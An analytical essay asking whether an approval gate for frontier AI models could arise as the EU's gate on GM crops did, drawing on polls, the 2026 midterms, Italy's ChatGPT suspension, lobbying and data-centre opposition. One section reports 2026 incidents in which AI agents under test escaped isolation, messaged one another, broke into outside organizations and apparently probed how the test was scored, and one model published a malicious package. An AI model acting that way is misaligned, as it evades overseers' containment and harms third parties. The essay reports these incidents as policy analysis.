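Other polls around the election put AI well behind familiar issues. Voters' top priorities in late October were the economy, health care and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). AP-NORC also found that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*). Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres, but in a Marquette poll they still ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

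Reason argues that these rankings understate the issue, because voters object to data centres mainly for raising electricity prices, and many named the cost of living as their top concern. If so, some of the apparent anger at AI was anger about bills, and cheaper electricity might calm it without any change in how companies release models.

The campaign gives mixed evidence. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who opposed data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control. Voters also backed nearly all of the local measures to restrict data centres. But Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that by then candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so opposing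 them no longer set anyone apart. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost even though he had said the state would stop issuing permits for them. Candidates in close races may also have advertised on the subject more, which would make the advertisements look less effective than they were.

The rise from under 0.5% to 3% is too small to make AI a leading issue, and the two questions were not identical. But politicians of both parties changed their positions in 2026 because they believed voters cared. European ministers also acted against GM crops before public opinion settled.

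### Mad cow disease and the AI break-ins

An accident can change how people see a technology even if it does little damage. In Slovic's comparison, a train crash that kills many people may change little because people already understand trains, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may frighten the public far more if it suggests that nobody fully controls the technology and that worse could follow.

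In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues described how this fear spreads, a process they called the social amplification of risk. Journalists, campaigners and officials choose which events to emphasize and interpret them for the public, who react to those interpretations as well as to the events. The reaction can cause new damage, such as lost sales or stricter laws, and can spread to other products. Journalists and institutions can also downplay a danger.

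Mad cow disease arguably made Europeans more likely to distrust official assurances about GM food. Newspapers then emphasized the risks of GM crops more than the benefits, and their tone seems to have influenced opinion more than the number of stories did.

The AI incidents of 2026 were much more closely connected to the technology. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large group of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

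On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during security tests it had set up incorrectly. The incidents went back to April. One model, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency.

These incidents fit Slovic's description of an alarming small accident. The companies had meant to contain the agents but failed, and some of the break-ins went unreported for months. But the victims were organizations, and most people had probably never used Hugging Face, whereas anyone who had eaten beef in the 1980s could wonder whether they had caught a fatal disease.

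Polls can't yet show how much the incidents changed public opinion. The rise in negative views to just over 50%, and the finding that over 70% thought AI was advancing too quickly, both date from May, before either company's break-ins became public. The September polls found more worry about jobs and the environment than a year earlier, but those worries have little to do with agents escaping a test. A fair comparison would need June and August answers to the same question about the risk that AI systems escape human control.

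The elections give only indirect evidence about whether people fear AI. Reports of the campaign mostly describe arguments about electricity prices, jobs and tax breaks for data centres. If the break-ins frightened many voters, candidates made surprisingly little use of that fear.

Officials reacted more visibly, with the EU AI Office sending requests for information in August. Governments can therefore tighten rules after an accident even if it makes little impression on voters. A gate created this way would start with less public pressure behind it than the EU's GM rules had, though a later accident that hurt ordinary people could increase that pressure.

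### Many worries, many demands

Opponents of GM food had several objections, but refusing permission for a GM crop answered all of them. A crop that nobody grows or sells can't cause an allergy, enrich a seed company or spread its genes. Campaigners could therefore make the same demand even if they disagreed about what was wrong with the product.

Refusing to let a company release a new AI model would answer some worries about AI much better than others:

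- People who fear losing their jobs may want limits on automation, or help for workers. Refusing one new model does little for them if employers can keep using older ones.
- People who worry about electricity bills and the environment can oppose a data centre or demand that its owner pay for the power. The building may run many models, including ones already on sale.
- Parents can ask for age limits or safer chatbots for children. They don't need to keep the underlying model away from adults.
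- People who fear deception can ask for labels on AI-generated images and text.
- People who fear a catastrophe have the clearest reason to want a dangerous model stopped. If they fear what a model might do during development, though, even a ban on its release comes too late.

Data centres have become the closest thing to a shared target for opponents of AI. Nazzaro and Frazin call them one of the few tangible forms of AI development. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told them that data centres represent voters' fears of being replaced by AI, losing their livelihoods and facing higher energy prices. People can see a proposed building, attend a hearing about it and vote against it. Companies usually just announce a new model, and American voters have no comparable chance to object.

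An approval gate could create that chance. If a government had to approve each frontier model, people with unrelated worries about AI could all press it to refuse the next one, much as opponents of GM food did with each new crop. Most Republicans and Democrats believe AI is moving too fast, and that belief could unite them. A refusal could be popular without solving every problem, because opponents could present it as a way to slow AI down.

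Such a coalition would be harder to hold together than the one against GM food. Once a government had dealt with electricity prices or children's safety separately, the people who cared most about those problems would have less reason to keep fighting model releases. Fewer partial measures were available to satisfy opponents of GM food. Labeling could satisfy shoppers who only wanted a choice, but campaigners who wanted the crop out of the fields would still have reason to fight.

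## Does wide everyday use protect AI from restriction?

Wide use probably protects the AI models people already have from a long ban. It does much less for models nobody has tried yet, which are the ones an approval gate would hold back.

The case that everyday use protects AI starts from a difference with GM crops, which offered shoppers little. Supermarkets could cheaply drop GM ingredients because ordinary soya and maize did the same job, but someone who works with a chatbot every day would notice its loss within hours.

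### The missing benefit of GM food

*GM Foods and the Misperception of Risk Perception* (Gaskell, Allum, Wagner and colleagues, 2004) used a Eurobarometer survey to test whether Europeans rejected GM food because they feared it or because they saw no point in it. Some people seemed to weigh the risks against the benefits, while others decided mainly on the benefits. Reassuring this second group about safety would not have changed their minds, because they still had no reason to want the product.

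Europeans accepted genetic engineering more readily in medicine. People with diabetes have injected insulin made by genetically modified bacteria since the 1980s, and no campaign has forced it off the market. EU governments also vote in committee on new medicines, including those made with GM organisms, with far less gridlock than over GM maize. GM maize never had a constituency like the patients who need these drugs.

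A lower price was not enough to protect a GM food. From 1996, two British supermarket chains sold a tomato purée made from GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind. It sold well at first, but both chains had dropped it by the end of 1999. Shoppers lost little, because they could easily buy another purée for a few pence more. By the same reasoning, AI users would lose most from restriction if they had no good substitute.

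### How many people use AI

In 2025, 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). National figures ranged from 18% in Romania to 48% in Denmark. About 25% of people in the EU used it for private purposes, 15% for work and 9% for formal education, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025).

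These figures don't distinguish people who tried a chatbot once from those who rely on one daily. They also mean that two-thirds of Europeans had not recently used generative AI, so they would not have lost a tool they were using if it had disappeared. When Eurostat asked non-users for their main reason, 64% said they had no need for the tools, and only 7% cited privacy or security concerns.

Use also falls with age, from 64% of those aged 16 to 24 to 7% of those aged 65 to 74. Older people usually vote at higher rates, so the age groups that use AI most make up a smaller share of voters than of people eligible to vote.

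Americans use AI more than Europeans do. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, estimated that about 55% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, up from about 45% a year earlier. The survey left out people over 64, so the gap with Europe is smaller than it looks. By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users worldwide in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025.

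### Italy without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI then withdrew the chatbot from Italy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder (2023).

The Garante set its terms within two weeks, in a decision summarized in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had to:

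- explain to people how it used their data, and let them object
- give a proper legal basis for training on users' data
- let people correct false statements about themselves, or have them erased if correction was impossible
- ask users' ages at once, and plan a stricter age check for later in the year
- run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. According to ANSA (2023), OpenAI had by then given users and non-users more information and easier ways to exercise their rights, in some cases outside Europe too. None of the terms required a less capable model.

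The authority kept investigating, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled that decision over a jurisdictional dispute, without ruling on the alleged breaches, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026).

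ChatGPT's popularity did not prevent Italy's order, and it is hard to tell whether popularity shortened the order. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and could easily meet the terms. A demand OpenAI could not meet, such as a chatbot that never states falsehoods about people, would have tested users' patience more.

### What Italian programmers lost

Programmers were among ChatGPT's earliest heavy users, so if the order hurt anyone's work, it should have hurt theirs. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared four working days before the order (27 to 30 March) with four after it (3 to 6 April). It used the change in the other three countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the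 order.

The main outcome was whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, such as adding code or reviewing someone else's. A second outcome was whether the user closed an "issue" (a reported bug or other task).

| Group | Active on an average day | Change in Italy | Closed an issue on an average day | Change in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 23.1% | +0.6 points, not significant | 1.4% | −0.5 points, significant |
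| Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.9 points, weakly significant | 0.9% | −0.2 points, not significant |
| More experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 points, not significant | 2.0% | −0.8 points, weakly significant |

Overall output barely changed. Less experienced users, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days, and then the effect shrank. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed. The increase in accepted changes held up after a correction for testing many outcomes at once, but the rise in activity became less certain.

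Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was giving beginners code with errors they couldn't recognize. They cite an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users missed the errors 39% of the time. But they can't rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction.

The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), had suggested the opposite. It covered about 8,000 users and reported that releases of finished software fell by around 50% for two working days, though only among users who listed an employer or other organization. The 2024 paper replaces that version, so the 50% figure should no longer count as evidence that the order damaged Italian output.

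Many Italians looked for a way around the order. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Italy appear to be in another country. On Google's 0-to-100 index, searches for VPNs were about 52 points higher on the first working day than expected from the pattern in other EU countries, and about 21 points higher on average over the week. Use of bridges, which are unlisted and harder-to-block entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by roughly 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

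These workarounds made the measured effect on output smaller than it would have been under a complete block. They may also have weakened the political reaction, because the people who most wanted ChatGPT could quickly regain access and so had less reason to complain to politicians.

The study is limited evidence of what a ban would do today. It covers four working days without an early chatbot, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a separate AI coding tool, throughout. AI systems now write far more code, and write it better, so a company that lost them would probably notice the loss more than these programmers did.

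### Customers' reaction to the loss of Fable 5

The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 took away a much stronger model, but people had used it for only three days. The shutdown frustrated customers across the cybersecurity and technology industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, called it a warning to businesses that build services on such models. NDTV Profit reported that critics argued the delay gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

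Many subscribers had paid for a better plan just to try the model. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* describes users discussing refunds on Reddit. Anthropic offered refunds only to people who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June. Customers in the EU reportedly had more success getting refunds than Americans, because EU law gives them 14 days to cancel a digital service.

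Much of the anger continued after the model came back. Anthropic's new safeguards send blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, and some developers complained that they were paying more for a weaker product. One testing group said Fable 5's debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9, though IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody has independently verified the result.

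Customers then won a dispute with Anthropic itself, which had planned to stop including Fable 5 in subscriptions on 7 July and charge for it separately. After an online backlash, the company extended access to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). From 20 July it kept the model in its more expensive plans, a decision that Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, attributes mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

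Anthropic had to listen to its customers because they could leave for a rival. They had no similar leverage over the Commerce Department, and accounts of how the department lifted the order describe negotiations with the company, not pressure from users. Anthropic's older models also stayed online, so the order did not show how people would react to losing Claude altogether.

### Popular products that governments restricted anyway

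People can depend on a technology and still want it controlled. Baumann and colleagues found that Swiss acceptance of AI fell as ChatGPT spread, and in YouGov polling from 2023, Americans who used AI tools more often were also more concerned about them. Regular users have seen the tools make mistakes, and may fear losing their jobs to AI one day. They could well support stricter rules while opposing a ban.

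Social media companies have far more users than AI companies had in 2023, and governments have still restricted them. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the largest platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Denmark's government and the lower house of the French parliament have backed a similar limit at 15.

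The people who lose most under these laws are too young to vote, and adults keep their accounts. A government could restrict chatbots for children in the same way. The Garante's terms already included a plan to keep out children under 13 and older minors who lack parental consent. Such rules can make a product less available without angering most of its users.

A total ban is harder to carry out. In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law by large majorities requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to the market. TikTok, which claimed 170 million American users, went offline on 18 January 2025 and returned the next day. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement until mostly American investors took over the business in January 2026. The law failed to keep a popular app offline, though Trump's own interest in a deal makes it hard to tell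 how much users influenced the outcome.

AI models already in use probably have similar protection. A government could suspend one for a few weeks, as Italy and the United States did, or impose age limits and stronger safeguards. Keeping every major chatbot offline for years would be much harder, especially in countries where many people use them at work. A restriction on only one company's model is easier to sustain, because most of its users can switch to another.

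### Models nobody has used yet

An approval gate for new frontier models would leave existing ones on sale. Users would lose only an improvement that they might have seen announced but had not built into their work. When the US government asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners, ordinary customers still had the chatbot they were already using.

A slow approval process would therefore face little resistance at first. Nobody can say which task a withheld model would have done for them. European shoppers likewise couldn't say how they would have benefited from GM crops that never reached the market, although they had little interest in the crops that did.

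Withheld models could still become a political issue if people could see what they were missing. If the EU delayed a model for a year while Americans used it, European programmers would read about it daily, and some would reach it through a VPN. Their employers could point to work that competitors did faster. Voters would find this loss more visible than any loss Europeans suffered from American farmers growing GM soybeans. The pressure would be weaker if every large market delayed the model together, because nobody would be able to demonstrate what it could do.

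The size of the improvement also matters. Users may hardly miss a model that writes slightly better emails, but they would care about one that found a treatment for their illness. Even then, they would have to believe in the benefit before experiencing it, and the developer promising it would have an obvious interest in exaggerating.

Existing use would protect new models more directly if developers also needed fresh approval to keep an old model on sale or fix a flaw in it. GM crops need their authorizations renewed, as Bayer's maize did. With a similar rule for AI, delays could break products that people already rely on, and those people would notice the gate within days. A government that wanted to avoid a backlash would exempt existing models and routine repairs, leaving unreleased models with few users to defend them.

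## Is the AI industry harder to restrict than the biotechnology industry was?

The AI industry is much richer than the biotechnology industry was in the late 1990s and spends more on politics, so it is harder to pass a law against its wishes. But the biotechnology industry's money did not stop Europe from restricting GM crops, and the leading AI companies are fighting one another over regulation.

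### Size and lobbying

Worldwide sales of GM crops grew from $75 million in 1995 to $2.1–2.3 billion in 1999 (James, 1999, *Global Review of Commercialized Transgenic Crops*). Monsanto, the American company that Europeans most associated with GM food, was worth $25.6 billion in December 1999 (Los Angeles Times, *Pharmacia & Upjohn, Monsanto to Merge in $26.5-Billion Deal*). Much of that value came from its drug business, which included a bestselling arthritis pill.

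By comparison, Lau and colleagues report that the chipmaker Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026. Adjusted for inflation, that loss was about 20 times Monsanto's entire value.

Most of the $140 million or more reported for American biotechnology lobbying around the turn of the century seems to have come from drug makers. According to GMWatch's *Biotech money-in-politics*, a campaign site's copy of figures from the Center for Responsive Politics, six companies that sold GM crops spent more than $53 million on federal lobbying from 1998 to 2002, while biotech drug companies and their trade association spent another $89 million. Judged against that combined total, it was still reasonable in 2023 to think that AI companies lobbied no harder than biotechnology companies once had, since OpenAI and Anthropic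 had only just begun to work in Washington.

The six crop companies therefore averaged about $10.6 million a year, or roughly $20 million in today's money. In 2025, Washington lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The comparison is rough, because the crop companies also lobbied about chemicals and other products, and some of the AI money may have come from companies that don't build models. But even with the drug makers included, biotechnology lobbying averaged about $53 million a year in today's money, so the 2023 judgement no longer holds.

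Older technology companies account for most of the lobbying spending. In 2025, Amazon spent $17.89 million and Alphabet spent $13.10 million on lobbying across all subjects, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI spent about $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six AI and technology companies early that year, more than one for every two members of Congress.

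By 2023, technology companies were spending over €97 million a year to lobby in Brussels on issues from privacy to competition law. Biotechnology has no comparable total because lobbyists there did not have to disclose their spending in the 1990s. Monbiot (1998), a columnist who opposed GM crops, described the biotechnology industry's campaign for patents on genetic material as the biggest lobbying effort the European Parliament had ever seen. The Parliament adopted the patent law, but five governments still halted new GM crops a year later.

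### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, American committees that can raise unlimited money for election campaigns, fought over AI regulation in the midterms. The table's figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) and, for some donors, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

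| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by its main committee |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
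| Primary of Alex Bores, author of New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores lost. Leading the Future's overall record is less impressive than it looks, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept showing that, by late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

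The AI industry's campaign spending also failed to buy politicians' lasting agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a closely linked committee spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Republicans did badly across the country, so her defeat is weak evidence about the effect of AI money. Still, politicians could see that accepting it might be a liability. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

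The AI industry can prevent a federal approval gate without a friendly majority in Congress, because a bill creating one would have to pass every stage there and get past the president, and opponents need to stop it only once. Seed companies in Europe were in the opposite position after the EU created its gate, since they needed approval for each crop and their opponents only had to block it. Lobbying by AI companies is therefore most effective before a gate exists.

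### How campaigners beat Monsanto

In the summer of 1998, Monsanto bought full-page newspaper advertisements promoting GM food. The American radio programme The World put the cost of the European campaign at $5 million. Public First spent more than that on the Bores primary alone, even allowing for inflation.

Monsanto's British advertisements cost £1 million and targeted the "upper socio-economic segment", according to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*. The company's own polling found that the share of British people who considered GM food unacceptable rose from 38% in October 1997 to 51% in September 1998, according to BioWorld (1998). The advertisements didn't prevent this rise, though they may not have caused it. In March 1999, Monsanto's president admitted that the European campaign had backfired and that activists had outsmarted the company, according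 to Farmers Weekly's *Monsanto admits GM promotion failed* (1999).

While Monsanto tried to win over influential newspaper readers, campaigners put pressure on supermarkets. Supermarkets had little reason to defend another company's soybeans against their own customers, and once one chain dropped GM ingredients, the others risked looking careless if they kept them. The British government also gave way, delaying commercial planting in October 1998 despite pressure from President Clinton, according to The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe*. Campaigners didn't have to outspend Monsanto, because shops and ministers had their own reasons to avoid a fight over GM food.

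The biotechnology industry did win one public vote, in June 1998, when Swiss voters rejected strict limits on genetic engineering by two to one. *Selling a Revolution* (Holder, 1999), a campaigner's account, credits a coalition of farmers, medical workers and patient groups. Scientists argued for the technology in the streets while the companies stayed in the background, and the coalition talked about medicine and jobs more than food. AI companies could copy this approach if hospitals and researchers were willing to argue for a new model, and patients who did the same would probably be more persuasive than a super PAC.

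### Where could campaigners press AI companies?

Cloud companies are the nearest equivalent to the supermarkets, since a few of them sell access to other developers' models and businesses often buy AI through them. But they also invest in those developers and build their own models, so a campaign would find it hard to turn them against the technology. They can still contribute to restrictions on a particular model. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its models, yet Amazon's research led to the order against Fable 5.

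Business customers could refuse to buy from an AI developer after a scandal, but most would switch to another model, which would probably help the developer's rivals. Supermarkets, by contrast, dropped GM ingredients altogether.

Employees have more influence over AI companies than over most industries, because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave for a competitor. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a military project that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google decided not to renew the contract. After the Bores race, OpenAI's staff objected so strongly to Brockman's political donations that he withdrew a planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, NDTV Profit reports. He had already given the same amount that year. Monsanto faced no comparable revolt, and few of its employees sided with its critics.

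Public opposition may also affect AI developers through their investors. Monsanto's shares fell 12% in 1999 despite the success of its arthritis drug, partly because consumers were rejecting GM food. CBS News reported that the company had trouble finding a merger partner for the same reason. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Shareholders who want growth might press a developer to avoid a long public fight, but they might equally press it to release models faster.

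### The contest with China

Biotechnology companies had support in the White House, and the dispute over their crops became a trade conflict between the United States and the EU. But nobody seriously argued that a country would lose its military standing without GM crops, whereas governments do make that kind of argument about AI.

The argument is that advanced AI could give a country a lasting military and economic advantage, and that Chinese developers will not wait for an American approval office. A month's delay would then lose the United States part of its lead as well as some sales. Officials could accept delaying a safe crop because another country's harvest posed no threat to them, but they would find it harder to delay a safe AI model if a rival could use the time to catch up.

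This objection to a slow gate is serious, but weaker than its supporters often claim. An approval gate controls release, so a company could keep developing a model while it waited for approval, and the government could use the model in the meantime. A short delay might barely affect the American lead, but a long one would affect it more because developers need revenue from current models to pay for the next ones.

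Releasing a model can also help China, whose developers may learn from its answers or use it for hacking. Officials reportedly had this fear about Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the Commerce Department stopped the model with export controls. Rivalry with China therefore contributed to the closest thing the United States has had to an approval gate. China itself registers AI services before they reach the public and still competes, which suggests that a country with a gate can stay competitive if the authority decides quickly.

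The Trump administration's own chip policy makes the argument harder to sustain, because a government that considers every month of its lead vital would have reason to hesitate before approving chip sales to China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped by then.

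Congress has drawn a different conclusion from the same rivalry. In November, members of both parties pushed to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

Voters seem to care less than politicians do about competing with China. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, told Miller and colleagues that the message "beat China" had failed to resonate in places where the party needed it.

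The rivalry with China would probably affect who runs an approval gate more than any other part of it. A president worried about China would resist a process in which several departments could each delay a model for months, but he might be willing to let one official block a model immediately on security grounds, as Lutnick did in June.

### Companies that ask for limits

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating how fast the industry moves and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. A few days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from within the industry, also called for limits.

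These calls may be sincere. A company that thinks AI is developing dangerously fast still risks losing customers and staff if it slows down alone, so it has good reason to want a rule that also binds its rivals. Anthropic has also given about $40 million to a political group that supports stricter oversight. Some of the pressure comes from employees who would gain little from keeping competitors out.

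Companies can also benefit from regulation. Audits and legal teams cost a large developer a small share of its revenue but could discourage new developers from entering the market. Slower development helps companies that are already ahead, and a single national law could replace stricter state laws. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026), a critical opinion piece, reports that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded it from liability for large-scale harms. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was funding opposition to state AI laws while the company published proposals for sharing the benefits of AI.

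Some of the evidence fits both readings. Anthropic asked for a statutory process after the government had shut down its models. Such a law would protect the public, and it would also protect Anthropic from another sudden order. A better test is whether a company supports rules that would burden it more than its competitors. The FRONTIER Act partly fits that description because its heaviest duties fall on about five of the largest developers and would not apply to a small newcomer. Anthropic's own draft is gentler because the government would have to persuade a judge before stopping a model.

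Companies that warn about their own products make restriction easier to defend, whatever their motives. Monsanto advertised GM crops to Europeans as good for the environment, so campaigners had to persuade people otherwise. Campaigners for restricting AI can quote warnings from the chief executives of AI companies. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, used such warnings after his re-election, when he accused technology leaders of building bunkers while they warned that AI could cause human extinction.

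AI companies may not get the rules they ask for. Biotechnology firms had reason to want common European rules, but the rules adopted gave governments a vote on every crop. Members of Congress who accept the need for a national AI law could likewise use it to require approval.

### Does it matter that the developers are foreign?

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a European government that restricts a model puts few domestic jobs at risk. GM crops were similarly easy to refuse because hardly any European farmers grew them. According to James, American farmers grew 28.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1999, while Spain grew 30,000 hectares and France and Portugal grew about 1,000 each.

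European ownership gave GM crops little protection. Bayer and BASF are German and Novartis is Swiss, but public anger concentrated on Monsanto, an American company. According to Reuters Events' account of the British campaign, newspaper stories about Monsanto spread quickly across the country and sometimes into the rest of Europe. An American AI company could become a similar target, even if a European developer sold a comparable product.

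Domestic developers can still change how governments negotiate. In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding AI Act rules on the models behind chatbots, partly to protect young European companies such as France's Mistral. The same three governments, whose abstentions had often kept votes on GM crops from reaching a majority, were less cautious about a technology they hoped their own companies would sell.

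Blocking foreign AI is also riskier for countries that depend on it. If European businesses came to rely on American models and had no equally good alternative, blocking the next one could leave them behind their competitors. The United States might also retaliate, since it has already treated Europe's resistance to GM crops as a trade dispute. Under the Fable 5 order, Washington cut off European users without asking their governments. That could persuade the EU to build its own models, but until those are good enough, it also gives governments a reason not to jeopardize the access they have.

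The EU has made a similar compromise over GM crops. European livestock farmers depend on imported soybeans, most of them genetically modified, and the Commission keeps authorizing GM imports even when member governments cannot agree. Refusing permission to grow GM crops costs Europe much less than blocking imports would. Governments would likewise find it easier to hold up an AI model if their businesses could use another one.

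## Are data-centre permits becoming a political gate?

A new data centre needs official permission, and in much of the United States protests and elections now influence that decision. These permits are a poor gate for frontier models, because officials assess land, power and noise rather than the models, and a company that loses one site can usually look for another. But if enough places refused, a shortage of computing capacity would slow every AI developer, however safe its models were.

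### Why a building is easier to stop than a model

A developer can release a new model on servers it already uses, but to add servers it needs a large plot of land, a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. A city council or county board usually decides whether a data centre can be built on the land, a state agency issues environmental permits, and a grid operator has to agree to connect it, so each of them can block that site.

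A data centre's costs are clearer to its neighbours than its local benefits. *UII UPDATE 472* (Uptime Institute, 2026) cites a Politico poll which found that support for a new local data centre would halve if it added $10 to monthly energy bills. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle has promised 1,000 long-term jobs, but the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026).

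A data centre resembles a field of GM maize more than a shipload of GM soybeans because it has an address and neighbours. An organic farmer next to the maize field may lose sales if GM pollen reaches his crop, whereas few people see the imported soybeans. When the EU let member states opt out of growing GM crops in 2015, 17 states and parts of two others did so within months. They could cite town planning, land use or the effect on farming, but they could not contradict EFSA's assessment of the environmental risks. American councils likewise reject data centres on planning grounds without judging the models that would run there.

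Countries that ban GM maize from their fields still import GM soybeans, and a town that rejects a data centre can still use ChatGPT. Each place therefore loses little by refusing, as long as enough others accept.

### How many projects has opposition stopped?

Three organizations count cancelled data-centre projects, but they use different criteria. Heatmap Pro, a research service, surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media to count projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that Relae counts projects that stopped because of community pushback. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) also includes delays, so its totals cover some projects that may still go ahead.

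Heatmap's 2025 count in the table comes from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Two of the Data Center Watch figures come from Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
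|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancellations | At least 25 | Less than in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Heatmap Pro | January to September 2026 | Cancellations | Not reported | At least $260 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Third quarter of 2026 | Cancellations | Not reported | About $130 billion |
| Relae | Third quarter of 2026 | Cancellations | 16 | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
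| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |

Heatmap Pro's figure for the third quarter is twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Both found a steep rise over 2025. Data Center Watch's total fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2026, so the increase has not been steady.

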